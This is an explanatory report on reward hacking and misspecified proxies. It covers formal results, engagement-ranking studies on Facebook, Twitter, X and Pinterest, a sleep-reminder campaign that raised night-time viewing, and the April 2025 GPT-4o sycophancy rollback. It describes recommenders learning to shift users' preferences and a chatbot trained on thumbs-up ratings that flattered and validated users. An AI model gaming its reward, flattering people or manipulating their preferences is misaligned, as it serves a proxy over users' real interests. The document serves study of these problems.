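"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot might still neglect the kitchen, but among fixed lists of rooms to clean, a list that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner.

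This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy ranks it above a robot that always cleans the kitchen, which has a proxy score of 0 but a true score of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all randomised policies, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a randomised policy can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction. Outside those two exceptions, at least one such adjustment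 moves the two rewards in opposite directions. The result still holds when the system can choose only among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist, but does not establish how likely training is to find one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It includes policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true goal, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Training a robot to clean dishes is very unlikely to produce such a policy. They wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also describe experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five.

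*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms closer to what a company would notice. It starts from a base policy, such as the system already in use, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the weekend example, if the base is two hours on the app, an increase to seven hours isn't hacking because welfare, at 4.38, is no lower than at the base, but an increase to nine hours is, because welfare falls below the base to 4.00. The drawback is that the result depends on the base policy, so if the existing feed is already bad for people, a new one can be nearly as bad without counting as reward hacking.

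### When people use more of what they value less

The weekend example treats the person's welfare as a known formula, but a platform usually has to infer welfare from behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when people do things they would rather not do. They compare this to a party guest absent-mindedly emptying a bowl of potato chips. A kind host who refills the bowl may make things worse, although refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

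Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides. After each item there is also a probability q that the considered self is still interested. Each item it wants is worth v on average, and each item costs W in time that the user could have spent on something else. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are

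session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to the considered self = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the considered self wants. The second part covers the items the user watches afterwards because the impulsive self keeps going. Those extra items lengthen the session and reduce its value. With v at 1.4 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

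| Version of the feed | Average session | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Original: q = 0.80, p = 0 | 5 items | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer: q = 0.83, p = 0 | 6 items | 2.4 |
| Harder to put down: q = 0.80, p = 0.50 | 6 items | 1.0 |
| Harder still to put down: q = 0.80, p = 0.67 | 7 items | 0 |

An A/B test on session length would show the same 20% gain for the second and third versions, although one helps users and the other halves what they get from the app. If the company makes the feed harder to put down than the last version in the table, the considered self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user quit "cold turkey".

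Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy. It fails because it infers their preferences from their behaviour, so a charity that offered a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if it saw only that behaviour. They suggest that platforms combine behavioural models with other data, and argue that even a small amount can help distinguish the two kinds of content.

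Absorbing content can leave people better off in this model. Suppose v rises from 1.4 by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p, because the gripping videos are also better. The net value then increases from 2.0 to 3.0 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and the average session has grown to about ten items.

The model makes two assumptions that matter for judging harm. The first is that the considered self knows the average value of a visit and stays away if it is negative. A new version of the app can therefore leave users worse off than an earlier one did, but not worse off on average than they would be without the app. This assumption doesn't fit people who open an app compulsively and regret it every time. The second assumption is that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt this view, but one could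 reasonably object that a person sometimes needs an evening of silly videos, whatever they think about it the next day.

### One reward for people who disagree

Even if developers knew each user's preferences perfectly, they would still have to combine them. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, as Meta's did, and the training data rarely records why people disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard method then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores.

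Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, while the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Y | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

X wins a majority against each alternative, but Y has the highest average win rate (0.725, compared with 0.55 for X). Standard training therefore gives Y the highest reward, and a chatbot trained on that reward will learn to give answer Y.

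Either result is defensible. Majority rule gives 55% of people their favourite and 45% their last choice. Borda count gives everybody their first or second choice but overrules a majority that directly prefers X to Y. A developer who uses the standard method has chosen between these outcomes, perhaps without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference training in general, since every training objective amounts to a rule for making a collective decision.

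Borda count also gives influence to whoever selects the alternatives. Z is nobody's favourite, but Y wins only because Z is included. If the developer leaves Z out, X wins by 55 to 45. In practice, the developer's own models usually write the answers being compared.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55% claim to prefer Z to Y, the sum for Y falls to 0.90 and the sum for Z rises to 1.00. X still has 1.10 and now wins, as those raters wanted. A company can try to prevent this by instructing and checking paid annotators, but it would have less control if it let the public vote on answers.

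Neither voting rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 points per user, although four out of five would vote against showing it.

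No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a vote looks the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot. A developer who wants to maximise average benefit has to collect other data, such as ratings of how much an answer matters. But this risks rewarding people who have extreme preferences or claim to have them.

### Conditions under which a proxy works

Proxies work best where improving what they measure also improves what they omit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier. A shopping site that rewards quick delivery may also get better stock-keeping, because a disorganised warehouse can't deliver quickly. But if the site's drivers can meet the target by speeding, the proxy does harm on the roads. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the delivery business works, which can't be learned by refining the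 formula.

A proxy can also work for a while, as viewing time does up to five hours in the weekend example. A company can use it safely if it knows roughly where the turning point is, or if it measures the true goal directly often enough to notice when the relationship changes. Evidence that a proxy tracked welfare last year doesn't show that it still does, because the system may have moved people past the turning point since then by increasing the proxy.

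Reward hacking is easier to avoid when there are few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that behave differently, some simplified or altered reward is informative and unhackable. Finding that reward requires knowing how the true goal ranks the policies. A company choosing between three versions of a feed could study each one directly to learn that ranking, but this would be impossible for the countless policies that a training algorithm passes through.

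With many raters, comparisons rank answers in the same order as average benefit if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. Random slips of attention might meet this condition. Disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't, because opinions about the grant differ by income, while opinions about essay tips probably wouldn't differ in the same way.

### Technical remedies and whose goal they protect

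Inverse reward design treats the reward an engineer wrote as evidence about what the engineer wanted. The system infers which goals would have made that reward a sensible choice in the situations the engineer had in mind. It acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations, where those goals favour different actions. If an engineer chose viewing time when the app offered only short tutorials, the system might avoid promoting eight-hour livestreams. The method infers the designer's goals, so it would help Korinek and Balwit's Mark only in the version where the polarisation dismays him.

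A developer can also limit how far training moves the system from a reference policy. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot's answers drift away from those of the model they started with. The weekend example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the system maximises

x₁ − β × (x₁ − 2)²

so that two hours is the reference and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1/6 it stops at five hours, which happens to be ideal. With β at 1/12 it goes on to eight, and with β at 1/20 it uses all ten. The penalty contains no information about friends, so whoever picks β has to know from somewhere else when to stop.

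Both this approach and the definition in *Correlated Proxies* treat the existing system as acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimal for the corrected proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. The true goal comes from the people who give the feedback, so a guarantee based on a company's annotators covers what those annotators can see and care about.

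Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as circumstances change. At two hours on the app, more viewing adds welfare at a rate of about 0.35 per hour, while more time with friends adds about 0.18, so viewing time is the right thing to reward. At five hours the rates are equal, and the company should stop rewarding it. The guarantee of improvement holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it could destroy something valuable for a trivial gain on the proxy, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The person who updates the proxy must also see the whole situation, but a video company doesn't know how much time its users spend with friends.

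The other proposal is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. In the weekend example, keeping time with friends at eight hours leaves two for the app, so nothing gets worse or better. The method is more useful when there is slack, such as an hour the person would otherwise have spent waiting for a page to load.

When a reward combines people's judgments, a developer can at least find out where they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate from the range did so for 13.4%,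 but its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking this way gives extra weight to the people who would dislike an answer most. That would help the low-income students, but it could also let a small group that strongly objects to a topic keep it from everyone else.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, take the individual user's benefit as the true goal. Their recommender suggests an outing only if the enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of getting there. They test it on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what the same person on a real platform would have done without the suggestion. The rule includes the burden of traffic on the traveller but not the delay the traveller causes other drivers.

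Constraints can protect those other drivers. A designer can rule out certain actions however much reward they would bring, instead of giving the harm a weight in the reward. Skalse and colleagues list this among the alternatives to simply maximising a reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers rely on restrictions most when they can't measure the work they care about. An app that can't observe friendships can still stop playing videos after five hours. Someone has to choose that limit, and one that suits one user will be wrong for another. But someone outside the company can set it, which can protect people whose welfare was never part of the company's goal.

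## Social media feeds that maximise engagement

Unlike in the weekend example, nobody has a formula for the welfare of a real feed's users, so researchers compare engagement with other things they can measure. They ask people which posts they want to see, or they change the feed for a randomly chosen group and record how those people feel, what they believe and how much they use the app. Some of Facebook's own findings became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents.

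### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

People were engaging less with Facebook in 2017. That December, the company quickly came up with a plan to rank its News Feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The change went live early in 2018. Gizmodo recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the metric as a way to put personal connections first.

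MSI scored each interaction by its type and by how the two people were connected. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, according to the Wall Street Journal figures in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments. The press accounts also differ on whether an RSVP to an event earned 15 points or 30.

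Facebook based these weights partly on experiments. A CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT describes tests in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after each kind of response, so the weights reflected how well a response encouraged people to keep posting. That was a sensible proxy if Facebook's problem was that people had stopped posting, but an argument under a post may be as likely as a kind comment to bring its author back.

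The weight on emoji reactions was more of a guess. Facebook introduced the love, haha, wow, sad and angry reactions in 2016, and from 2017 its ranker counted each one as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Nieman Lab (2021) reports the reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it shows that the post made a stronger impression. But an angry face can mean that the reader disliked the post, as Zuckerberg acknowledged, and the ranker would then show that post to more people.

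In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's head, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were going viral. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal give his example, a BuzzFeed post about things white people say. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. At 15 points per comment and one per like, those comments would count as much as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the News Feed change had forced them to post more negative messages, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

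Facebook's own researchers saw similar patterns. According to Nieman Lab, a 2019 internal report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. The Brazilian outlet Canal Meio quotes an internal study from that November, which found that angry, haha and wow reactions seemed more frequent on low-quality political news and health misinformation than on other civic and health posts. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth only 0 to 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

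These documents are good evidence of what the weights were and what Facebook's staff thought of them, but weaker evidence of how the weights affected people. None of the findings above compares users who got the new ranking with a random group who kept the old one. American politics was bitter in 2018 for other reasons too, and publishers who were losing readers had a motive to blame the algorithm. Still, Facebook cut the emoji weight, which suggests that the company considered the reward misspecified. Other proposed fixes faced concerns that they would reduce engagement, according to Newser.

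### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter gave outsiders a better chance to test engagement ranking, because users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In April 2023 the ranked feed used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers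 vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
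| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed, so the audit is not evidence that most people would prefer a chronological feed. For political tweets, however, engagement ranking picked angrier ones that users wanted less. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Together, these results show on a real product the gap between use and considered preference that Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts.

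Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers keep users coming back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. The researchers tested this by keeping the ten tweets each participant rated highest out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A reward based on stated preferences might therefore serve users better and still do little for the public, if the public has an interest in political opponents hearing each other. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour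 of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without this loss of opposing views. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts could get different results with either method.

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets at one moment, and participants read every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The ranker also influenced the chronological feed used as a baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranker has shown them.

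### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study: people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments at Meta that limited reshared posts, political advertisements or content from like-minded sources also found no effect on political attitudes.

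These experiments are the best evidence against the view that engagement ranking polarises voters. They were large and randomised, and some outcomes were measured as late as three months after the change. But as Milli and colleagues point out, ranking could still have an indirect effect. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts by people and publishers who have learned to write for the ranker, and an experiment on individual users can't remove that influence.

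Three newer experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, Gauthier and colleagues paid its users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged posts before users saw them. Stray, Baker and colleagues did the same for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Both teams asked people to rate how warmly they felt toward the political parties, from 0 to 100 degrees.

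| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Feelings about the parties | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: chronological to ranked | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No significant change | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: ranked to chronological | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile political posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | Other party 2.11 degrees warmer | No significant change |
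| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile political posts added | 529 | 7 days | Other party 2.48 degrees colder | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X: five other rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook −0.37 minutes a day, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

The numbers of people include the control groups, who kept their usual feed.

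Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for Meta's null results. Meta's study only turned ranking off, so it could have missed effects that had already happened. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the other way changed none of these views. The researchers think this is because people who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher.

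Another possible explanation is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers couldn't observe. It is also unclear how much of the conservative shift came from rewarding engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with ranking for engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the owner's preferences. The ranked feed also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. An outsider can't tell whether this happened because people engaged less with news or because somebody at X lowered its score.

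Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of moving hostile political posts down people's feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and marked it as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds were classed as hostile. Moving these posts down cut participants' exposure to them by 91% and made participants feel less angry and sad while scrolling, although the effect on emotions had gone by the final survey. The gain in warmth toward the other party could plausibly be between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees.

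Engagement did not fall measurably when the hostile posts moved down, but the experiment was too small to establish that a platform could demote them without losing much engagement. In the group that received extra hostile posts, people reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this doubling wasn't statistically significant. Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones.

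Stray and colleagues ran the longest of the three tests. They tried five rankings, including one that moved constructive posts higher in the feed and one that added news from a range of sources. On average, the rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Their effect on time spent differed between platforms but was at most 22 seconds a day in either direction. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, so a ranking that slightly reduces polarisation may be less pleasant to use.

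The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the analysis left out many of the 17,095 people who installed it, including those who removed it within a week. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to write differently, but nobody has tested this.

### Counting later visits

Platforms can defend engagement more generally by arguing that people who regret their time on an app will eventually stop using it, so a company that rewards use over months instead of minutes should serve them well. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because its users quit once their visits do them more harm than good.

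An invented example shows how a longer horizon can change the ranking. Clip A keeps a viewer for 10 minutes and gives an 80% chance that the viewer returns for another session. Clip B keeps the viewer for only 8 minutes but gives a 90% chance of return. If every later session goes the same way, the expected total viewing time is

m + p × m + p² × m + … = m ÷ (1 − p)

where m is the minutes per session and p is the chance of return. A system that counts one session shows A, by 10 minutes to 8. A system that counts all sessions shows B, because A yields 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 minutes and B yields 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80.

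B overtakes A only at the sixth possible session. After five, A still leads by 33.6 minutes to 32.8, so an A/B test that ended before the sixth would favour A. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of γ per session, the total becomes m ÷ (1 − γp), and B's total is higher only if γ is above about 0.77.

Pinterest, a platform for browsing and saving images, has put a version of this into production. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, start from an ideal reward that equals 1 if a user returns and is active within a set period, and 0 otherwise. They could not easily train on it because returns are delayed and it is hard to tell which earlier images led to them, so they looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts return.

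The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who saved images or followed long chains of related images were more likely to increase their use this much. People who clicked more also seemed more likely to do so, but once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen, more clicks predicted a lower chance of the increase. The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one person whose use increased this much and one whose use didn't, the model would rank them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

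The team used these results to build several "downstream rewards". One gives an image credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later ones. Another penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once. A third encourages images outside a person's established interests, if the person engages with them. Pinterest trains its rankers to predict these outcomes by supervised learning, without a full reinforcement learning system. It generally chooses the weights so that measures of user return improve while immediate engagement stays level.

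The first reward raised weekly active users by about 0.1% in an A/B test. Overall figures for the home feed improved under the first version of the penalty, which counted any image abandoned within one second, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The team then shortened the limit to half a second for those users. In a month-long test of the new version, total time rose by 0.35% and people hid and reported fewer posts.

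The drop in hidden and reported posts is the closest these results come to evidence that users were happier. Wang and colleagues measure "long-term user value" by return and other activity, and they do not report asking users whether a visit was worthwhile. They also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.2 hours when they split sessions at five minutes. Both satisfied users and people with a habit they'd like to break would behave that way.

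In the example above, clip B might have its 90% return rate because it belongs to a cooking course that viewers find useful, or because it ends on a cliffhanger that they resent. The system predicts 80 minutes of viewing from it either way. A clip that teaches someone to fix a leaking tap for good might have a lower return rate. Retention is a better proxy than one evening's viewing time when bad experiences drive people away, but it is a late signal, because a feed can become much less useful to people before they quit.

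### When the system changes what people want

A system optimised over a longer horizon also has an incentive to change what its users want, an effect called preference shift. Suppose a viewer with mixed tastes watches 6 minutes per session. If the app shows only partisan clips for three sessions, the viewer watches 4 minutes each time but comes to like them, and afterwards watches 9 minutes per session. Changing the viewer's tastes produces less watch time over three sessions (12 minutes instead of 18) but more over ten (75 minutes instead of 60).

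Evans and Kasirzadeh named this behaviour in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) and demonstrated it in a simulation. Their recommender, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method on simulated media users, learned to polarise them with early recommendations because it could then please them more reliably with later ones. The researchers had programmed the users to respond this way, so the result is evidence that ordinary training can find such a strategy where one exists, but it doesn't establish that one exists for real viewers.

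Carroll and colleagues proposed a safeguard in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. They then penalise the recommender if the predicted changes fall outside a range they treat as safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference. In their simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

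On a real platform, both the prediction and the safe range would be hard to get right. The logs come from people who already use a ranked feed, so they contain little information about how tastes would develop without one. Somebody also has to decide which shifts in preference are harmful. A music app that gradually introduces a listener to jazz changes preferences too, and many listeners would welcome the change.

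The closest field evidence is the X experiment, in which seven weeks of ranking changed whom people chose to follow, an effect that lasted beyond a single session. But the study provides no evidence that X's ranker planned this change, since a ranker that only predicts the next reaction would also show people new accounts they might follow.

### A sleep reminder that raised night-time use

A ranker can also learn something unwanted from an attempt to restrain it. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the campaign, which ran as a randomised experiment for about a week in spring 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos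 for a random 10% of its users until each had received one.

The researchers followed 100,000 people from that group and 100,000 from the rest. Night-time use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. For someone who spends the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day on the app, that is about two and a half more minutes a day. Total use stayed roughly 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

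The platform chose the groups at random, so the campaign almost certainly caused the increase in use. Luo and colleagues argue that it worked by giving the ranker new information. In their account, the ranker had previously shown some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders were celebrity content, and the ranker adjusted when people watched them. Afterwards, those people's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime, sports and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of books and news. Their use of live streams, which a separate part of the app supplies, did not change.

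This explanation is an inference, because the researchers could not look inside the ranker. Some details fit it less well, such as games gaining more than celebrity entertainment. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, perhaps because the ranker was choosing better videos or because the celebrities had made people fonder of the app. Luo and colleagues point to larger changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences are not statistically significant. Only about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, so the estimated effect on those who saw one because of the boost is very large. Their night-time use rose by an estimated 93% after a video that generally lasted under thirty seconds, a result that needs repeating on another platform.

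However the campaign worked, it did not change the reward. The platform still scored videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted according to its business goals. The ranker therefore treated someone who watched a favourite singer say goodnight at 2 a.m. as someone who enjoyed that sort of video at that hour. A penalty on night-time viewing would have created an incentive to show less at night.

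The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so the extra viewing may have pleased people more than it tired them. The campaign still failed at its stated aim of reducing late-night use. It increased engagement for the platform, which earns money from advertising and shopping in the feed. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could deliberately run similar campaigns to find out what else their users would watch, but acknowledge that this fits poorly with the purpose of the original campaign.

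## Chatbots trained on user approval and engagement

Chatbot companies can ask users whether they liked an answer, while video platforms have to infer enjoyment from viewing time. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI doesn't have to pay for these ratings as it does for annotators' judgments. In April 2025, OpenAI added the ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, it withdrew the new version for being sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

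### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward as a weighted mixture of signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

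A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the reward is a weighted average of a primary score and a thumbs score. A frank answer about someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on thumbs, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.4, the gushing answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or describe the primary signal, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis, which the company called an early assessment.

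Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Both results looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company decided to launch the update despite the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups was likely to do well on them. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model on something other than these measures.

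The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

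*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details that the company's account leaves out. Four employees said that the chosen version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns", so the evidence that return rates influenced the choice comes from these interviews.

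According to the same report, GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Its sycophancy suggests that the April changes amplified an existing tendency.

For OpenAI, HH was a case of reward misspecification. Its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, users complained loudly, and the company had its own reasons to act. It would have less reason to remove milder flattery that brought people back and drew no complaints. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the practice of releasing only updates that improve retention to reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues made a similar comparison with human-driven RL.

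### What OpenAI changed, and later measurements

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, let users choose between default personalities, and explore "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves. In its fuller account, the company reported adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously and announce even subtle changes, and it planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

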